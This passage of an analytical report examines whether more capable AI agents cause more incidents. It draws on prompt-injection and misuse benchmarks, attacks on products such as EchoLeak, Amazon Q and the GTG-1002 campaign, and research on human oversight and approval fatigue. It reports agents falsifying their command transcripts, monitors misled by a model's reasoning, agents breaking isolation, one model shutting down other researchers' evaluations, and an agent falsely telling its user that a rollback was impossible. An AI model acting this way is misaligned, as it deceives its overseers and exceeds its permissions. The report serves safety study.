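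The breaches are still evidence about controls despite the faulty isolation, because deployers make configuration errors too. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That supports strong isolation, but it also means that preventing the incidents depended on a setting nobody had checked.

### Monitors that agents can mislead

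Monitoring can catch what isolation misses, but monitors that rely on what the agent writes can be misled by it. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents to several monitors. The cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model had concluded that it was in a simulation, and a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the incident because it accepted the model's argument.

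This monitor failed because the thoughts Mythos 5 wrote down were convincing but wrong, not because the model hid them. A different problem arises when a model writes less about its misconduct, as OpenAI found Astra does compared with Sol. The same monitor, with the same settings, could then miss more violations.

Agents at OpenAI also learned to falsify the record of their actions. They replaced part of the system that runs their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the cases it noticed were small tests, such as making a command that should have printed "REAL" appear to print "SPOOFTEST". METR adds that more sophisticated falsification would have been harder to detect.

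OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied for the investigation. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, but neither account establishes whether they do. METR's team worked independently and had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

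## Are more capable agents easier for attackers to turn to harm?

Nobody wanted the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic to attack outsiders, but people also turn agents to harm on purpose. A third party can plant instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection), or the agent's own user can ask for something harmful.

Either way, the attack works only if the agent goes along with the request and carries it out competently. Greater capability can make the first step less likely and the second more likely. A stronger agent may be better at noticing that an instruction hidden in an email didn't come from its user, but if it follows the instruction, it is more likely to complete the task. As with overreach, a new agent that goes along less often can still do more harm if it succeeds more often when it does.

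### Agents too weak to hijack

Early evidence suggested that agents' greater skill helped attackers. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran 629 tests in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. In each test, the agent gets an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's appointments, and comes across a planted instruction, such as to send a security code to a stranger. Software then checks the accounts to see whether the attack succeeded.

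Among ten models tested against the same attack, the more capable ones tended to be more vulnerable. Command R+ completed 25% of the ordinary tasks when not under attack, and the attack succeeded against it 1% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 48%. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between capability and attack success was about 0.79. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, which was nearly as capable as GPT-4o, but the attack succeeded against it only 11% of the time.

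Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting the instruction. This sometimes protected GPT-4o too. One attack told it to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, and it often did one but never both. A stronger agent would probably have done both, so a low attack success rate in a weak model is poor evidence that it resists attackers' instructions.

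### Training against planted instructions

By 2025 the pattern had mostly disappeared. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AISI, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules. The more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but the relationship was too inconsistent to rely on. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but very different robustness. The study measured capability with a test of difficult science questions, which is a crude guide to skill as an agent.

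All 22 models broke their rules repeatedly. The organisers then collected 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after a single attempt at each, and most models broke them in nearly all scenarios after ten attempts.

Developers have since trained their models to resist such attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate planted instructions during training so that the model learns to ignore them. In OpenAI's internal test, these indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, about an eighteenfold drop.

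Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. This version of the benchmark uses 19 scenarios and only indirect attacks, so its results are only roughly comparable with those from 2025, but the improvement is far too large for the change in the test to explain all of it.

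In another test, OpenAI checked whether messages from other agents could mislead an agent. During a browsing task, the agent could find a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

The newest models are more capable than those of 2024 and much harder to hijack. Training is the most likely reason, since OpenAI credits it directly and earlier gains in capability did not bring comparable gains in resistance. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) found that behavior on AgentDojo's tasks still varied substantially across 13 models from six providers.

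### One attempt or a hundred

Models that are equally resistant to a single attack can differ when an attacker tries repeatedly. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Mythos 5, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 all have an attack success rate of 0.1% with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, attackers succeed twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5.

OpenAI's improvement also looks smaller when attackers can retry. On a separate Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, with 15 attempts per scenario, attacks had a success rate of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, a threefold improvement rather than an eighteenfold one. The two tests use different attacks, so the ratios wouldn't necessarily match. Astra also had its safeguards on in the Gray Swan test, and these may account for part of the improvement.

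Another weakness of fixed lists of attacks is that a model can do well on familiar attacks and still fail against new ones. Anthropic therefore also uses attackers that refine their methods against models. The table gives its results for three models. In the coding, computer and browser rows, the models used extended reasoning and the figures are success rates per attempt.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
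|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | 9.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Coding, no safeguards | 7.03% | 0.0% | 0.45% |
| Operating a computer, no safeguards | 7.14% | 0.43% | 0.82% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | 5.9% | 29.7% |
| Browser, existing safeguards | 0.5% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Browser, updated safeguards | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is the most capable of the three and the best on the fixed benchmark, but it does worse than Mythos Preview on every adaptive test without safeguards. In the browser test, it is five times as easy to hijack as Mythos Preview. The differences in the computer test are small and come from only 14 scenarios, but the browser test has 129.

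The browser results also come close to a test of fixed controls. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are about equally vulnerable, but with the same existing safeguards, attacks succeed 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. The safeguards blocked about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, and 78% of those against Mythos 5. Greater capability doesn't explain this, because the same safeguards blocked only about half of such attacks on the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. A deployer who switched to a stronger or weaker model would have had to test the safeguards again. Anthropic fixed the problem by updating the safeguards.

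More reasoning doesn't reliably protect agents from attacks either. Letting Opus 4.8 reason at length cut attack success from 17.4% to 7.0% in the coding test but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test.

### How much hostile text an agent reads

Anthropic's browser test counts only the planted instructions that the model viewed, because models of different ability take different routes through a website. This is a fair way to compare resistance, but it leaves out how many planted instructions each model encounters. An agent that opens three times as many pages to do a more thorough job will encounter more of them.

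At OpenAI's rates, as many attacks would succeed against Astra as against Sol if Astra read about 18 times as much hostile material. One user's agent is unlikely to encounter that much more, but a company that goes from asking occasional questions to running agents that read every incoming email could easily exceed that increase.

Real attackers usually have a harder time than the testers. Anthropic notes that attackers rarely know the exact deployment they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can plant one instruction on a public page and wait for thousands of agents to read it. In the competition, attacks developed against the more robust models also tended to work on others.

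Limiting an agent's tools can stop an attack that the agent fails to recognise. In one of AgentDojo's defences, GPT-4o chose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text. An agent asked to summarise emails could then read them but not send any. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. That share would probably grow as people give stronger agents broader jobs, which need more tools.

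### Users who ask for harm

Attackers can misuse an agent without deceiving it about who is giving the orders. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 with variations. The agents used simulated tools and were scored on how much of each malicious task they completed. Harmless versions of the same tasks measured each agent's ability when it had no reason to refuse.

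Many models complied with a large number of the tasks without a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. A simple jailbreak made them comply more often and left their skills largely intact. Within a model family, the more capable models scored higher on tasks they didn't refuse. The tasks were fairly easy, so the study mostly tests models' willingness to comply.

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the user hides the harmful purpose of a request. Its benchmark, OASIS, has 375 harmful tasks, 60 harmless ones and 53 simulated tools. The harmful tasks vary in how many steps they need and in how well an innocent-looking workflow hides their aim. Each model chose its own tools in one condition and was given the correct tool for each step in the other. The harm score is the average share of a task's harmful steps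 that the agent carried out.

| Model | Refusals, choosing its own tools | Refusals, tools supplied | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 0.137 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0% | 95.2% | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 93.9% | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 73.1% | 0.341 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 63.2% | 0.300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 0.689 |
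| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 40.0% | 0.789 |

Every model refused less often when it also had to choose the tools. Ma and colleagues call a model brittle if this drop is large, and conclude that the most dangerous models are both highly capable and brittle. Their example is Qwen3-235B-Thinking, whose refusal rate fell by 43 percentage points. The other large Qwen3 model is about as capable but refuses far more reliably, so capability alone doesn't determine how dangerous a model is.

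The numbers support the warning about brittleness better than the claim that capability magnifies harm. The much smaller Qwen3-32B has the worst harm score. Dividing each harm score by the share of tasks the model didn't refuse suggests that both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking carried out about 94% to 95% of the harmful steps in those tasks. The small model could already do nearly everything the OASIS tasks required, so greater skill could add little harm. Comparing larger and smaller models from the same company also shows no consistent pattern. The larger Gemini did worse than the smaller one, the two GPT-5 models did about equally well, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking did somewhat better than Qwen3-32B.

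Concealing a task's aim consistently reduced refusals, but adding steps did not. Some models seemed safer on the longest tasks, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the models failing to plan the work and ending in what looked like a refusal. A more capable agent would lose this accidental protection. Better recognition of harm might not replace it, because the models, when asked beforehand, put the chance that these tasks were harmful above 99%, and many still went ahead.

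GPT-5 made about three-quarters of its refusals after starting a task, whereas most other models almost never stopped once they had begun. Stopping partway helps when a task's harmful purpose becomes clear only after a few steps, as often happens when the user conceals it.

Refusal rates did not improve steadily in Anthropic's 2026 results. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, ten times each and without extra safeguards. Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.6% of the time, Mythos Preview 95.4% and Mythos 5 90.3%, so Mythos 5 complied about twice as often as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was also more useful to legitimate security staff, completing 99.6% of permitted requests compared with 91.1% for Mythos Preview.

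To measure skill separately, Anthropic tested versions of its models with less training to refuse. In a simulated campaign to discourage voters, Sonnet 4.6 met 41.8% of the criteria for success, Mythos 5 met 67.1% and Opus 4.8 met 73.3%. The normal versions refused almost immediately. In this test, newer models had more potential for harm, but refusals kept the actual harm near zero. Any failure of those refusals would therefore be more harmful with the newer models.

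### Attacks on real products

Exploiting EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, required little skill from the agent. Copilot only had to find some confidential data and include it in its output, which a much weaker model could also have done. A stronger model could hardly have made the attack more effective, but it might have recognised the planted instruction.

In July 2025, an attacker got code into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers add to their editor. The code instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error in the code prevented it from running and that the attack affected no customer's resources. Amazon then replaced the release.

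Better resistance to ordinary prompt injection might not have helped, because the instruction came from the product itself and the agent would have received it much like a request from its user. To refuse, the agent would have had to object to the deletion, not just distrust the source. Deleting files is also easy, so a weak agent could have done as much damage as a strong one.

Skill mattered much more in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that GTG-1002, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The group posed as a legitimate security company and split its attack into tasks that looked routine, the kind of concealment OASIS tests. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

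Security researchers interviewed by Ars Technica doubted that figure, and asked why attackers would get so much more out of these models than other users do. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence other defenders could check. The percentage also depends on what counts as work, and Anthropic didn't explain the calculation in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. If work is measured by the number of commands, an ordinary scanning program also does most of it in many attacks, although a person has chosen the target and decided what to do with the results.

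Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. A more capable model would probably make fewer of these errors, so the same group could attack more organisations without adding people. That would increase the harm unless the newer model also refused more of the disguised tasks or Anthropic caught the group sooner.

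## Do controls stay fixed when agents improve?

Controls rarely stay fixed for long outside a test. People give a better agent harder jobs and watch it less closely, and developers sometimes add restrictions because of what it can do.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses a mountaineering analogy to explain how the model could be its best-aligned and still pose the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the expert for harder climbs and the expert can lead them to the most dangerous parts. In the accompanying risk report, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

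The expert would presumably be safer than the novice on the same climb, so the comparison is about what happens when the route changes. But only one of Anthropic's three reasons for the higher risk requires a change in controls, which is that people give a capable model more autonomy and oversee it less. The other two apply even if the controls stay the same. A capable model can do more harm when it acts badly, and it often works in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, which makes casual oversight less effective.

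Anthropic's staff often gave Mythos Preview broader access than earlier models and checked on it less, because it had seemed unusually reliable. The company then saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful. Limiting the model's permissions to that researcher's own jobs would probably have prevented most of the damage.

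Yet in every assessment that isolated the model's tendencies, all of these versions looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the added risk to greater capability and the new uses it made possible. Alternatively, the tests may have been too easy, since Anthropic says its automated audits could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where such incidents happened. Knowing Opus 4.6's incident rate in the same internal work would help decide between these explanations.

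Anthropic's risk ratings have kept rising, from "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 to "low rather than very low" in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the latest rise reflects greater uncertainty after the break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests. The company thought its arguments likely still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These ratings are coarse judgements, and they can't show how much of the risk comes from a model's ability and how much from its access.

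### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users also loosen controls when nobody has released a new model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asks them to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.)

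Anthropic thinks that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interrupting can't replace approving actions in advance when the harmful action takes a second, as when Antigravity wiped a drive. Many interruptions weren't about safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start.

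The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. They grew smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic doubts that capability was the only cause. If users' habits change gradually, comparing the weeks just before and after a release measures the effect of a model swap better than comparing one year with the next, because habits stay roughly constant over those weeks.

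People are also less often involved when agents do harder work. A person was involved in 87% of the actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's API on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

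An approval step can become less effective even if its settings stay the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Exposure has also grown. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025, and that the average Claude Code user spends about 20 hours a week with it.

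### Twice the code, less human review

A company's review process can change just as much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product.

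The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and merged pull requests per engineer rose slightly more, 2.31-fold. More people were also contributing, so total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
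| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew even more than their share, because total volume also rose. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. (This assumes that the shares and the volume have roughly the same starting date.) Reviewers were working harder, since the number of pull requests with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the code arrived faster than they could read it.

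Even so, the damage He and colleagues could measure didn't increase in proportion. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. But these measures miss security holes and faults that take a long time to appear, and a team that reads less of its code may also notice fewer problems that would lead it to undo a change.

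He and colleagues could not separate the effects of better models and growing use, because each release coincided with a steep rise in use and the logs didn't record which model a developer had chosen. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may have changed less.

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In a typical period, the review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors may account for most of the gap.

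### Operators of earlier machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for faults and take control when one occurs. But operators lose skills they no longer practise, and even a motivated person can't watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. If the machine makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

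Her paper is an argument built on earlier research. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) tested part of that argument by combining the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it coped worse and knew less about what was going on. These losses seemed most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action.

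Those experiments varied how much of the job the machine did, which is closer to an agent's autonomy than to its capability. They therefore support a prediction about someone who switches on automatic approval, but provide little evidence about someone who changes only the model. Replacing a chatbot that explains an error with an agent that fixes it crosses the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified, but changing an agent's model doesn't, because the agent already chooses actions.

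Bainbridge's point about attention applies better to agents, because a more capable agent makes fewer errors for its reviewer to find. Suppose an old agent proposes 50 harmful commands in every 10,000 and its reviewer catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. A new agent proposes only 10, but if the reviewer has stopped reading altogether, all 10 get through, as many as before. If the reviewer used to catch 95%, only 2.5 of the old agent's harmful commands got through, so four times as many would get through with the new agent under the same approval rule. Complete inattention is an extreme assumption, but the example shows that more protection is lost when a more careful reviewer stops paying attention.

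The findings about recovery apply less well to software agents. A pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the aircraft, whereas someone whose agent has deleted a database needs a backup more than manual skill. Software teams can also test code before they release it, and agents can ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But an agent can also give a fluent but false account of a failure, as Replit's did when it told its user that a rollback was impossible.

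### When developers tighten controls

OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of GPT-6 Astra's. During the pause it strengthened isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring and raised its standards for alignment. It kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. It also ran the planted-target test on Astra before release.

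Some of the new controls apply to customers' tasks. Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. In software that calls the model directly, the task ends. A Codex user who replaces GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra and changes no other settings gets a more capable agent under tighter controls. If that user then sees fewer incidents, the monitoring may be the reason. OpenAI warns that the monitoring will sometimes halt legitimate work, and a user who sees many false alarms may start approving everything.

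Anthropic relaxed its supervision of Mythos Preview after internal use began, but it also tightened some controls. It kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for a 24-hour round of alignment tests, whereas staff could use earlier models as soon as a version seemed ready. It also urged outside customers not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

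These changes respond to how agents have behaved as well as to what they can do. Users manually approve fewer actions after weeks of smooth work, and developers add restrictions after a serious breach. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, but it was released under controls that the breach had prompted. A model released after a bad incident can therefore look safer than the one before it only because its controls are stricter.

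### The model and everything that changes with it

The expected number of incidents is the product of the number of runs, the chance of an opportunity, the attempt rate and the success rate of attempts. A change in exposure or controls can therefore hide an effect of capability or be mistaken for one. In the hypothetical cases below, 10% of runs offer an opportunity, and either model A or model B replaces the old model.

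| Case | Runs | Attempt rate | Success rate | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 2% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Model A, nothing else changed | 10,000 | 1% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Model A, three times the runs, approvals switched off | 30,000 | 1% | 16% | 4.8 |
| Model B, nothing else changed | 10,000 | 2% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Model B, twice the runs, tighter isolation | 20,000 | 2% | 2.5% | 1.0 |

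Under the old conditions, model A is slightly safer than the old model, and model B is four times as dangerous as the old model. But suppose users of A run it more and stop approving its actions, while the company that deploys B isolates it better. Incidents would almost quintuple with A and stay level with B, and an outsider who counted them would probably conclude that A was the dangerous one.

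With controls fixed, model A reduces incidents by 20%, but releasing it multiplies them by 4.8 overall. That total combines a factor of 0.8 for the model itself, 3 for the extra runs and 2 for the missing approvals (0.8 × 3 × 2 = 4.8). A company that can lock its settings and limit its runs should use the fixed-controls figure. Because most users won't lock their settings, the total is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release the model or a regulator concerned with how many people it will harm.

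The total effect also depends on choices that people could make differently. If users of A had kept their approvals, the total would have been 2.4, and if they had also kept to 10,000 runs, it would have been 0.8. Reporting only the 0.8 would leave out how people predictably behave once an agent works well, but the easiest remedy is hard to see if all 4.8 is blamed on the model.

Even when controls stay fixed, the effect of a more capable model on incidents depends on how strict those controls are. A sound test in a strict sandbox might find no difference between the new model and the old one, but that result could mislead someone who plans to run the new model with open network access and no approval requirements.

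Measuring the two effects requires different experiments. A company could measure the effect with controls fixed by randomly assigning runs to the old or new model and locking the settings. To measure the total effect, it would assign whole teams to one model or the other and let each team change its permissions, workload and review. The second experiment would have to last for months, because users' approval habits changed over hundreds of sessions in Anthropic's data.
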